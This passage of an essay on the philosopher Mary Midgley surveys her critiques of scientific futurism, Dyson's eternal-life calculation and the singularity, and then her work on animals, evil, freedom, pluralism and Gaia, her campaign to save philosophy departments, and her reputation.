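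This complaint is consistent with Midgley's denial that there is a gap between facts and values. The facts in her orphanage example were about what children need, whereas Wilson's readers learn only that biology will advance. She thought that writers in this tradition considered a future obligatory because it was coming, and also took its goodness as a guarantee that it would come.

She was kinder to the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who shared the hope of Omega man but worried about whether the great majority of people, who make no discoveries, play any part in human progress. He decided that they had not lived in vain if they "made the effort to climb". Midgley thought this a dreary verdict on nearly the whole human race. Dobzhansky's final ideal, however, was brotherly love, which people can practise without first evolving into a new species.

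When Midgley complained about prophetic chapters, some scientists told her that everyone knew not to take the first and last chapters of a book seriously, because they were fluff for the general public. She wrote, "Putting these prophecies in a special part of the book will not disinfect them," and argued that aiming them at the public made things worse, since the public was least able to spot the fluff.

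### Myth and religion

Midgley called evolution "the creation myth of our age". By "myth" she meant a pattern of imagery, not necessarily false, that organises how people see the world. Two people may agree about every fossil, but if one pictures evolution as an escalator and the other as a bush, they will probably disagree about what comes next and whether the newest species is the best. In *Science as Salvation* (1992), she describes myth-making as "a vital human function", so she wanted scientists to notice when they were doing it, not to stop. In *The Myths We Live By*, she later applied the same approach to biotechnology, comparing people's hopes for it with the errors of the alchemists.

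Her comparison with religion depends on her view that a faith is mainly a sense of having a place in a larger whole, whose aims give meaning to a person's own and can justify sacrifice. A faith doesn't require belief in a god, which Taoism and early Buddhism did without, or in life after death, which seems to have played no part in early Judaism. But strong devotion isn't enough to make something a faith. Golf may matter more to somebody than anything else, yet no system of thought explains why golf should come first or why other people should live by it.

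The visions of Day and others do offer such a system. In them, people's purpose is to help evolution on its way, humanity or its descendants will survive forever, and science is the power that will save them. In *Against humanism*, Midgley writes that evolution has replaced the journey to heaven, with a destination "probably in outer space".

She also thought these visions distracted people from present problems. A plan to build superior people offers no immediate help with famine, the arms race or damage to the natural world, because human beings take twenty years to grow up. It might even lead people to neglect these problems "in the hope that the superpeople will solve them for us". This objection is fair against a programme that needs money and laboratories, but much weaker against speculation, since a physicist who spends a few months thinking about the distant future takes nothing from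 famine relief.

### *Science as Salvation* and Dyson's calculation

In 1989–90 Midgley gave the Gifford Lectures at Edinburgh, part of a series founded to promote natural theology, the study of God by reason. Mastin's archive entry, *Science and Salvation*, uses their original title, which became *Science as Salvation* when they were published as a book. Religion Online's *Scientific Dreamers and Religious Speculation* observes that this book concentrates on physicists, whereas the earlier one focused on biologists. *Pork Pie in the Sky*, an editorial in the journal *Philosophy*, lists her main subjects as Bernal, the biologists J. B. S. Haldane and Jacques Monod, and the physicists Freeman Dyson, Paul Davies, John Barrow and Frank Tipler. None of them was an artificial intelligence researcher, although Dyson, Barrow and Tipler all considered the possibility that minds could one day run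 on machines.

Bernal predicted that people would colonise most of the universe and turn the stars into "efficient heat-engines", which would keep the universe habitable for vastly longer. But he was more careful than his prophecies suggest. He began his book with the words "There are two futures, the future of desire and the future of fate", and added that human reason had never learnt to separate them. Midgley drew much the same distinction between ideals and predictions. Dyson took up Bernal's ideas, and *The Pipe Dreams of Physicists* (McCray, 2015) reports that he judged them largely accurate in a 1972 lecture.

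Dyson also proposed adapting humans to live outdoors on Mars. Midgley replied that a biologist who offered to breed winged pigs would first have to explain how to overcome the limits of a mammal's skeleton, and that Dyson owed his readers a similar explanation.

Barrow and Tipler went further than Dyson. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), they described an "Omega Point" at which life will control all matter and will have stored every piece of information that it is logically possible to know. They made the comparison with religion themselves, suggesting in a footnote that a theologian might call this life omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient. In *The Idea of Salvation Through Science* (1992), Midgley asked what the information was for. "Storage is for use", she wrote, crediting the point to Aristotle, and so storage cannot be the aim of everything. Barrow and Tipler might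 reply that knowledge is good in itself. Aristotle thought so too, but he valued the activity of contemplating what one knows, and storing information does not amount to contemplating it.

Dyson's paper *Time without end* (1979), which he gave as lectures in New York in 1978, contains an actual calculation. The physicist Steven Weinberg had recently written that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more it also seems pointless. Dyson set out to show that life could continue for ever in a universe that expands for ever, although the universe grows colder and each galaxy has only a limited supply of usable energy.

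Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on how matter is arranged, not on the kind of matter. If so, minds could move from flesh and blood to something better suited to the cold, perhaps a cloud of electrically charged dust. He also assumed that a creature rebuilt to run at half the temperature would live at half the speed without noticing. Each of its vital processes would use half as much energy and happen half as often, so the creature would need only a quarter of the power. In general, if θ is its temperature, its speed of thought is proportional to θ and the power it needs is proportional to θ². Each thought therefore uses less energy as the creature cools.

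A society that grows colder to have endless thoughts on a finite supply of energy must still get rid of its waste heat. Dyson showed that the most heat it can radiate is proportional to the cube of its temperature, θ³, which shrinks faster than the heat it produces. Below a certain temperature, a society that was always awake could not cool itself.

Dyson's solution was hibernation. The society thinks for a while and then sleeps while its radiators go on shedding heat. Suppose that both its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. Its average rate of experience is proportional to their product, t^(−3/4), so its total experience grows as t^(1/4), without limit. Its power use depends on the waking fraction multiplied by the square of the temperature, so it falls as t^(−9/8), fast enough for the total energy used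 over all future time to be finite. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present humanity could live for ever on about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours.

In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which undermines this result if the cause is a constant dark energy. Space would then never cool below a certain minimum temperature, so Dyson's society could not keep lowering its own temperature indefinitely, and its finite store of energy would eventually run out.

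Even if the physics had held, it would have shown only that experience could continue, not that such survival was worth having. Dyson thought it was, because there would always be "new information coming in, new worlds to explore". Midgley imagined Dyson's descendants short of energy, with nothing else going on around them. They would hibernate a good deal, and when awake they could perhaps "do mathematics and talk quietly about it to each other". This would be a thin existence for the kind of animal she had described in *Beast and Man*. It might suit a cloud of dust, but it is hard to see why people should regard the cloud's survival as their own.

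She was unfair to Dyson in some respects. She wrote that his scheme dodged the second law of thermodynamics, but the society he imagined obeys that law and merely uses its energy more slowly. She also attributed to this way of thinking the view that life now has no meaning unless our species goes on for ever, which Dyson did not claim in his paper.

Dyson was also open about his values. He quoted Monod's ban on "any mingling of knowledge with values" and said he would defy it. He called himself a philosophical optimist and admitted that this might bias his answers. Midgley rejected Monod's ban too. Dyson also asked when immortality would be worth having. He thought it hardly worthwhile for beings who had to erase all trace of their origins to make room for new experience, so he worked out how their memory might keep growing. Midgley could fairly have asked him to consider more questions of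 that kind.

### Machines and the singularity

Midgley's *What Is Philosophy For?* (2018) appeared a few weeks before she died. She wrote it in exasperation at what she called a "reductive, scientistic, mechanistic, fantasy-ridden creed", and much of it is about machines. She objected to "machine-worship", the habit of expecting machines to make our decisions and solve our problems, and especially to the idea of a coming "singularity", when machine intelligence would quickly move beyond human control or understanding.

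The case for a singularity begins with a secular argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. A machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could do the same in turn, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe how the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil developed such ideas. Moravec and Kurzweil expected computer hardware to improve exponentially until machines matched people and then overtook them. They thought people could keep up by merging with the machines, and that intelligence would eventually spread across the universe. Kurzweil said of that prospect, "That's about as close to God as I can imagine" (Williams, *The Singularity Is Near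 by Ray Kurzweil*).

Geraci reached a comparison like Midgley's by studying ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He argues that in both the apocalypses and scientific futurism, people feel trapped in failing bodies and look forward to living in a transformed state in a glorious new world. In Moravec's version, they get there by copying their minds into machines.

But a belief's religious appeal does not make it false, and Good's argument is just as strong or weak whether or not it resembles religious prophecy. Many people who take the singularity seriously also don't expect it to save them. The philosopher Stephen Cave, reviewing a collection of essays on the subject, reports that Tipler argued for the "inevitable goodness" of the singularity. Most of the other contributors followed Hume in separating intelligence from values, so they thought a superintelligent machine might be malign.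 In effect, they agreed with Midgley that intelligence does not guarantee decent aims.

Midgley's best reply is that she used the comparison to explain why people believed these prophecies, and argued separately that the prophecies lacked support. In the 1987 article she distinguished blind faith from "open-eyed faith". George and Robert Stephenson's backers needed faith to invest in railways, but they could watch the engineers test their work at each stage. Nobody could check Day's Omega man like that. She also accused the prophets of a double standard, since they dismissed religion for promising pie in the sky while making such promises themselves. "If the fungicide shares the vices of the fungus, something has surely gone wrong," she wrote. She did not use "religious" as an insult, and thought awe was a proper part of science. Her reply works well against Day, who offered little besides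 the prophecy, but Good offered an argument, and anyone who rejects his conclusion has to find fault with that argument.

Midgley's main criticism of the singularity was that intelligence is not one measurable thing, so it makes little sense to imagine machines moving ever higher up a single scale. Reasoning, she wrote, includes "pondering, brooding, speculating, comparing" and many other activities. This does not refute I. J. Good's argument, because his machine only needs skill at designing machines. It is a better argument against people who expect such a machine to be wise as well and would therefore let it decide how they should live.

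Midgley also held that intelligence requires consciousness, and that even the most admirable machines cannot make better choices than the people who program them. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Unless such machines are conscious, which few people would infer from a proof, much of what Midgley called intelligence does not require consciousness.

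## Other books, public campaigns and reputation, 1980–2026

The books on scientific futurism were only part of what Midgley wrote after she retired. *The Works of Mary Midgley* (Kidd, 2015) lists more than 280 items, from scholarly articles to pamphlets and podcasts. In four of her other main books, she applied the account of human nature in *Beast and Man* to animals, evil, freedom and the self.

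### Animals, evil, freedom and the self

In *Animals and Why They Matter* (1983), Midgley argued that moral concern can and should cross the boundary between species. The philosopher Peter Singer had compared favouring one's own species with racism. Midgley shared his concern for animals but thought the comparison misleading, because a zookeeper has to know whether to prepare for a hippopotamus or a queen bee, while a host can look after a guest without knowing his race. She thought it natural to put our own species first, as parents put their own children first, and saw no reason why either preference should exclude concern for others. People have always lived with other animals, in what she called a "mixed community". Dogs, horses and cattle could join human societies because they were already social and could form bonds with the people who tamed them. Those people had to understand the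 animals in return. An elephant driver's life, for example, depended on reliably telling whether his elephant was frightened or angry.

Midgley's idea of a mixed community explains well what people owe a sheepdog, but it is less helpful for a wild octopus or one hen in a shed of thousands. In *Mary Midgley and The Necessity of Philosophy* (Blog of the APA, 2025), McElwain explains that Midgley recognised several overlapping grounds for concern, including special need, kinship and wonder. The hen is clearly in need, but if her suffering is the main reason to help her, Midgley's position is close to Singer's.

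In *Wickedness* (1984), Midgley asked how people come to do evil if their nature is not evil. She answered that wickedness is a failure of ordinary human capacities, such as sympathy and courage. Fear, for example, is a useful motive, but a coward has nothing to balance it. An atrocity therefore doesn't require a special evil motive or a separate kind of person. An official who draws up lists for deportation may want only promotion and a quiet life, and avoid thinking about where the trains go. Evil can be an absence and still be powerful, just as cold is an absence of heat and can kill. The hardest case for this view is the torturer who enjoys his work, because he not only lacks pity but wants his victim to suffer. Midgley could say that his pleasure grows out of a common wish for power, which pity normally restrains. That is plausible for a bully, but less so for someone who ruins himself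 to hurt an enemy. According to Somerville College, this book in particular brought her invitations to broadcast discussions.

*The Ethical Primate* (1994) is about how an evolved animal can be free. Midgley returned to Darwin's account of conscience and his example of a swallow that abandons her chicks when the urge to migrate becomes stronger than the urge to feed them. The swallow flies south and presumably forgets, but Darwin thought that a bird with a human memory would be tormented by remorse. A creature with such a memory needs priorities, and Midgley thought morality began as a way of setting them. On her account, people are free to the extent that they can act as a whole when their desires conflict, instead of obeying whichever desire is strongest at the moment.

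Midgley was defending the difference between someone who thinks about her conflicting desires and someone who is merely driven by them. This difference remains even if both people's actions have causes, so she could accept a determinist's point that genes and upbringing also determine how well a person thinks about her desires. Her account is less helpful to anyone who believes that blame is fair only if the person could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances.

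Midgley wrote *Are You an Illusion?* (2014) in reply to Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had written that a person's joys, memories and sense of identity are "no more than the behaviour of a vast assembly of nerve-cells". She told Times Higher Education that her reaction was "Bugger this! It's gone on too long." She argued that subjective experience is as real as anything physical. In a *Spiked* obituary, Harkness (2018) quotes her question to people who call the self an illusion: "just who it is that is being thus deluded?" This is a good reply to anyone who denies that experience exists, because having an illusion is itself an experience, but it does not show that a single lasting self has all of a person's experiences.

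It also does not refute Crick, who had not said that joys are unreal. Water consists of nothing but molecules and is still wet. Midgley also feared that Crick's view would lead doctors to treat mental illness as a physical malfunction and ignore what their patients thought and felt. But a doctor who agrees with Crick still has a reason to talk to patients, since on Crick's view conversation changes the brain too. Midgley needed to show that a complete account of the nerve cells would leave something out.

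### Many maps

Her argument for this was scientific pluralism, the view that there are many independent forms and sources of knowledge. In *Pluralism* (2002), she compared the branches of knowledge to the maps at the front of an atlas, each of which can answer only some questions. A political map of Europe marks a frontier with a black line, although the countryside looks much the same on both sides. A map that replaced the line with purely physical facts, such as the positions of fences and forts, would not show a traveller which laws and language to expect on the other side, and whoever drew it would still have to decide why to mark fences and leave out voles or dandelions.

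One of Midgley's examples was the sentence "George was allowed home from prison at last on Sunday." A physicist could describe the path of George's body from one building to another and the forces that moved it. A physiologist could explain that his heart beat faster at the gate because adrenaline had entered his blood. A psychologist might add that he was afraid his children would not know him. A lawyer would say he was free to go because a parole board had ordered his release, and a historian could explain the words "at last" by describing two earlier failed applications.

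These explanations answer different questions about the same event, so they don't compete. The physical details hardly matter to the lawyer, since George would have been just as free if he had gone home by bus instead of on foot. But the explanations still have to agree, so if a camera shows George in his cell on Monday, the lawyer has made a mistake.

The chemist Peter Atkins held that subjects such as history and law survive only because a full physical account would be too cumbersome for daily use. Midgley replied that a full physical account of George being allowed home on Sunday would contain nothing that meant "allowed", "home" or "Sunday", so it would not be a longer version of the same statement. Times Higher Education's *Life is too big for atomic minds* calls her case against this kind of reductionism decisive.

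Physics may still be the basic map in another sense. Two worlds that were alike in every physical detail, past and present, could hardly differ over whether a parole board had released George. But he could be released in two worlds that differ physically, because he took the bus in one and walked in the other. The legal facts therefore depend on the physical facts in a way that does not hold in reverse. Maps in an atlas are not related like this, since a complete map of rainfall would not determine where the frontiers are. Physics also applies everywhere, so no law or economic policy could make a perpetual-motion machine work.

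Midgley denied that physics reveals a deeper reality and called it "one kind of abstraction among others". She was right that physics doesn't supply every explanation worth having, which is enough to refute Atkins. But she gave too little attention to the evidence that everything else depends on what physicists study.

Midgley accepted that simplification, whether reducing many things to one or a whole to its parts, can be a useful first stage. *Mary Midgley and our need for good philosophy* (Kidd, 2018) describes the second stage as weaving the messy details back in. For example, a botanist who wants to identify a leaf looks at its structure and asks what sort of tree it came from and where the tree grew, rather than putting the leaf through a centrifuge and listing its molecules.

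### Plumbing and the Newcastle department

In "Philosophical Plumbing" (1992), Midgley compared philosophy to plumbing because both deal with a complicated, hidden system that people ignore until something goes wrong. People rely on concepts inherited from earlier generations, and when these stop working, somebody has to examine them. Mac Cumhaill and Wiseman stress that she thought this took both a lawyer's precision, to take the old concepts apart, and something like a poet's imagination, to find new ones.

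Her main example was the social contract, the idea that people's obligations rest on an agreement among them. It had been useful against kings who claimed to rule by divine right. But in a passage that Banno (2021) quotes in an online discussion of the paper, she noticed "distinct patches of damp" around it. Animals and small children cannot make agreements, so it is hard to see how a contract could protect them. In an earlier essay, "Duties Concerning Islands", she had imagined Robinson Crusoe deciding to destroy everything on his island before sailing home. He would break no agreement, but most people would think he had done wrong.

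Midgley's comparison of philosophy to plumbing makes philosophical disputes look easier to settle than they are. Everyone can see when a pipe leaks, but a defender of the social contract may deny that the theory has a flaw, or propose to fix it by letting trustees represent those who cannot speak for themselves.

Midgley also had to defend philosophy as a university subject. In the 1980s British universities closed philosophy departments at Aberystwyth, Bangor, Exeter, Leicester, Strathclyde, Surrey and elsewhere. Her husband headed the Newcastle department from 1982 to 1986, according to The Independent. In Women in Parenthesis' *Midgley on the 1980s battle to save philosophy*, Kidd writes that Midgley blamed Margaret Thatcher's government, but also the fashion for "centres of excellence", a low regard for teaching, and the practice of underfunding small departments and then making them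 spend what they had on justifying their existence. In 1985 philosophers founded a National Committee for Philosophy to co-ordinate the subject's defence.

In June 1986 Midgley wrote to leading British philosophers and asked them to explain publicly why philosophy mattered. She asked where they had said that it was not "the obvious and proper first candidate for the chop". A. J. Ayer, whose early views she and her friends had opposed since their student days, sent a supportive letter to *The Times*. Renford Bambrough arranged for the journal *Philosophy* to print her appeal, which appeared as a guest editorial in 1988.

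Accounts of the other responses differ. Dyer says that only Ayer protested, and Mac Cumhaill and Wiseman write that she largely met with silence. Kidd reports two private replies. Peter Strawson told her that people should do philosophy for its own sake, not for its usefulness. Michael Dummett refused to help because he thought philosophy so difficult and technical that only properly competent people should do it. Midgley told Times Higher Education that one philosopher, whom she did not name, had replied that people should study the subject only at Oxford "and perhaps at Harvard". This may also have been Dummett. These accounts are consistent if Dyer is counting public protests and Kidd is counting replies.

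As Kidd notes, Strawson's answer was beside the point, since closing departments would leave fewer people able to do philosophy for its own sake. Dummett's answer might justify concentrating research in a few places, but it ignores teaching. A former Newcastle student, writing in UnHerd, remembers that the Midgleys welcomed their students into their home and taught him to connect abstract thought with real life. He graduated in the year the department closed. The university said the department was not financially viable.

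When Midgley later gave her papers to Durham, she pointed out the folder on this campaign and said, "this was one project that failed". Some of those involved formed the Applied Philosophy Ideas Section, which met until her death. Newcastle has since rebuilt its philosophy department, which now has almost a dozen staff.

### Gaia, animal welfare and disarmament

James Lovelock, an independent scientist, proposed that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. He named it Gaia, after the Greek goddess of the Earth. Dawkins objected in *The Extended Phenotype* that natural selection could not have produced such a system, because planets do not compete and reproduce. Lovelock and Andrew Watson answered in 1983 with a model of a planet covered in daisies. Dark daisies absorb sunlight and grow best while the sun is faint, so they spread and warm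 the planet. As the sun grows hotter, pale daisies spread instead and cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The temperature stays fairly steady, although no daisy grows in order to regulate it. The model shows that such regulation is possible, but not that it happens on Earth.

Midgley wrote the pamphlet *Gaia: The Next Big Idea* (2001), helped found a Gaia Network the same year, and edited the essay collection *Earthy Realism* (2007). Mac Cumhaill and Wiseman explain that she considered the climate crisis a conceptual emergency. She thought that people who picture themselves as separate individuals, surrounded by lifeless resources, will struggle to see why damage to the living world concerns them. In the Gaia picture, people are instead parts of a larger whole.

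She also said that Gaia carried an "implicit moral imperative", which is open to the objection she had made to E. O. Wilson, that people cannot learn what is fair from a scientific theory. She had a better answer than Wilson, because people need a habitable planet much as the children in her orphanage example need lasting attachments. But this need gives people a reason to look after the Earth only for their own sake and that of other creatures. She also believed that the Earth matters in itself, which Lovelock's science does not show.

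Her other campaigning was more practical. In 1986 she gave a memorial lecture on conflicts and inconsistencies over animal welfare, and the Durham catalogue lists *Freeze Matters* (1987), a collection of her *Guardian* articles on nuclear disarmament. She got her only police record for sitting down at an anti-nuclear demonstration in Oxfordshire. In the *London Review of Books* she mocked both sides of the nuclear debate for their stereotypes, writing that supporters of the weapons saw their opponents as "well-meaning, ignorant amateurs and probably women".

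### Honours and reputation

*Animals and Why They Matter* won an Italian award, the Premio Gambrinus Giuseppe Mazzotti, in 1986. Midgley shared it with Konrad Lorenz, whose work had first interested her in animal behaviour. The prize included a set of plates, which she still used in 2014 and called "the only solid prize I have ever won". Durham University gave her an honorary DLitt in 1995, and Newcastle made her an honorary Doctor of Civil Law in 2008. In 2011 she won the first *Philosophy Now* Award for Contributions in the Fight Against Stupidity. She also received the Edinburgh Medal. Some websites call her a professor, but she retired as a senior lecturer, the rank *Philosophy* gave her in its *Notes on Contributors*.

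Academic interest in her work grew late. Kidd and Liz McKinnell edited *Science and the Self* (2016), a volume of essays in her honour, and Durham University Library holds about five metres of her papers. In Parenthesis, a research project based in Durham and Liverpool, studies her together with her friends Anscombe, Foot and Murdoch. Still, Dyer wrote in 2020 that university courses did not routinely include her. Two group biographies, Benjamin Lipscomb's *The Women Are Up to Something* (2021) and Mac Cumhaill and Wiseman's *Metaphysical Animals* (2022), later brought the four friends to a wider public.

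More recent scholars have concentrated on her own philosophy. *Mary Midgley's meta-ethics and Neo-Aristotelian naturalism* (Robson 2024) examines her relation to the revival of Aristotle's ethics. The American radio programme *Philosophy Talk* devoted an episode to her in May 2025, and Routledge published a second edition of the anthology *The Essential Mary Midgley* in 2026. Robson has also edited *Midgley on Moral Philosophy and Ethics*, which the publisher scheduled for 30 November 2026 and describes as the first volume on her moral philosophy. Its table of contents lists chapters by Lipscomb on *Wickedness* and by Tom Whyman on Midgley as a critic of the Aristotelian revival. McElwain's *Mary Midgley on What Matters*, based on conversations with her between 2011 and 2018, is due on 10 December.

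These scholars disagree with the common complaint, made by Harkness, that Midgley spent more time finding weaknesses in other people's grand positions than building a theory of her own. Midgley gave the complaint some support when she said, "What makes me write books is usually exasperation," a remark quoted in the Oxford obituary. But the same obituary credits her with a positive account of what philosophy is for, and Public Discourse argues that she was the first of the four friends to make a positive proposal for moral philosophy. That last claim is doubtful, since Murdoch published *The Sovereignty of Good* eight years before *Beast and Man*.

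Midgley's books are better evidence of her thought than her quarrels are, because the ideas in them are connected. Dyer says the books all grew out of the first, *Beast and Man*. Midgley's accounts of freedom and wickedness both build on its idea that people need reason to arrange their conflicting motives. Her pluralism treats knowledge in a similar way, as a set of partial views that people have to fit together.

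McElwain explains that Midgley gave sentient beings "social claims" on us, and plants, species and ecosystems "ecological claims". Her theory does not settle hard cases. Suppose goats on an island like Crusoe's are eating the last specimens of a rare plant, and the only way to save it is to shoot the goats. Midgley's account explains why the goats and the plant both matter, but it does not settle whether to shoot. She would have replied that no formula could, and that people have to judge such cases one at a time.
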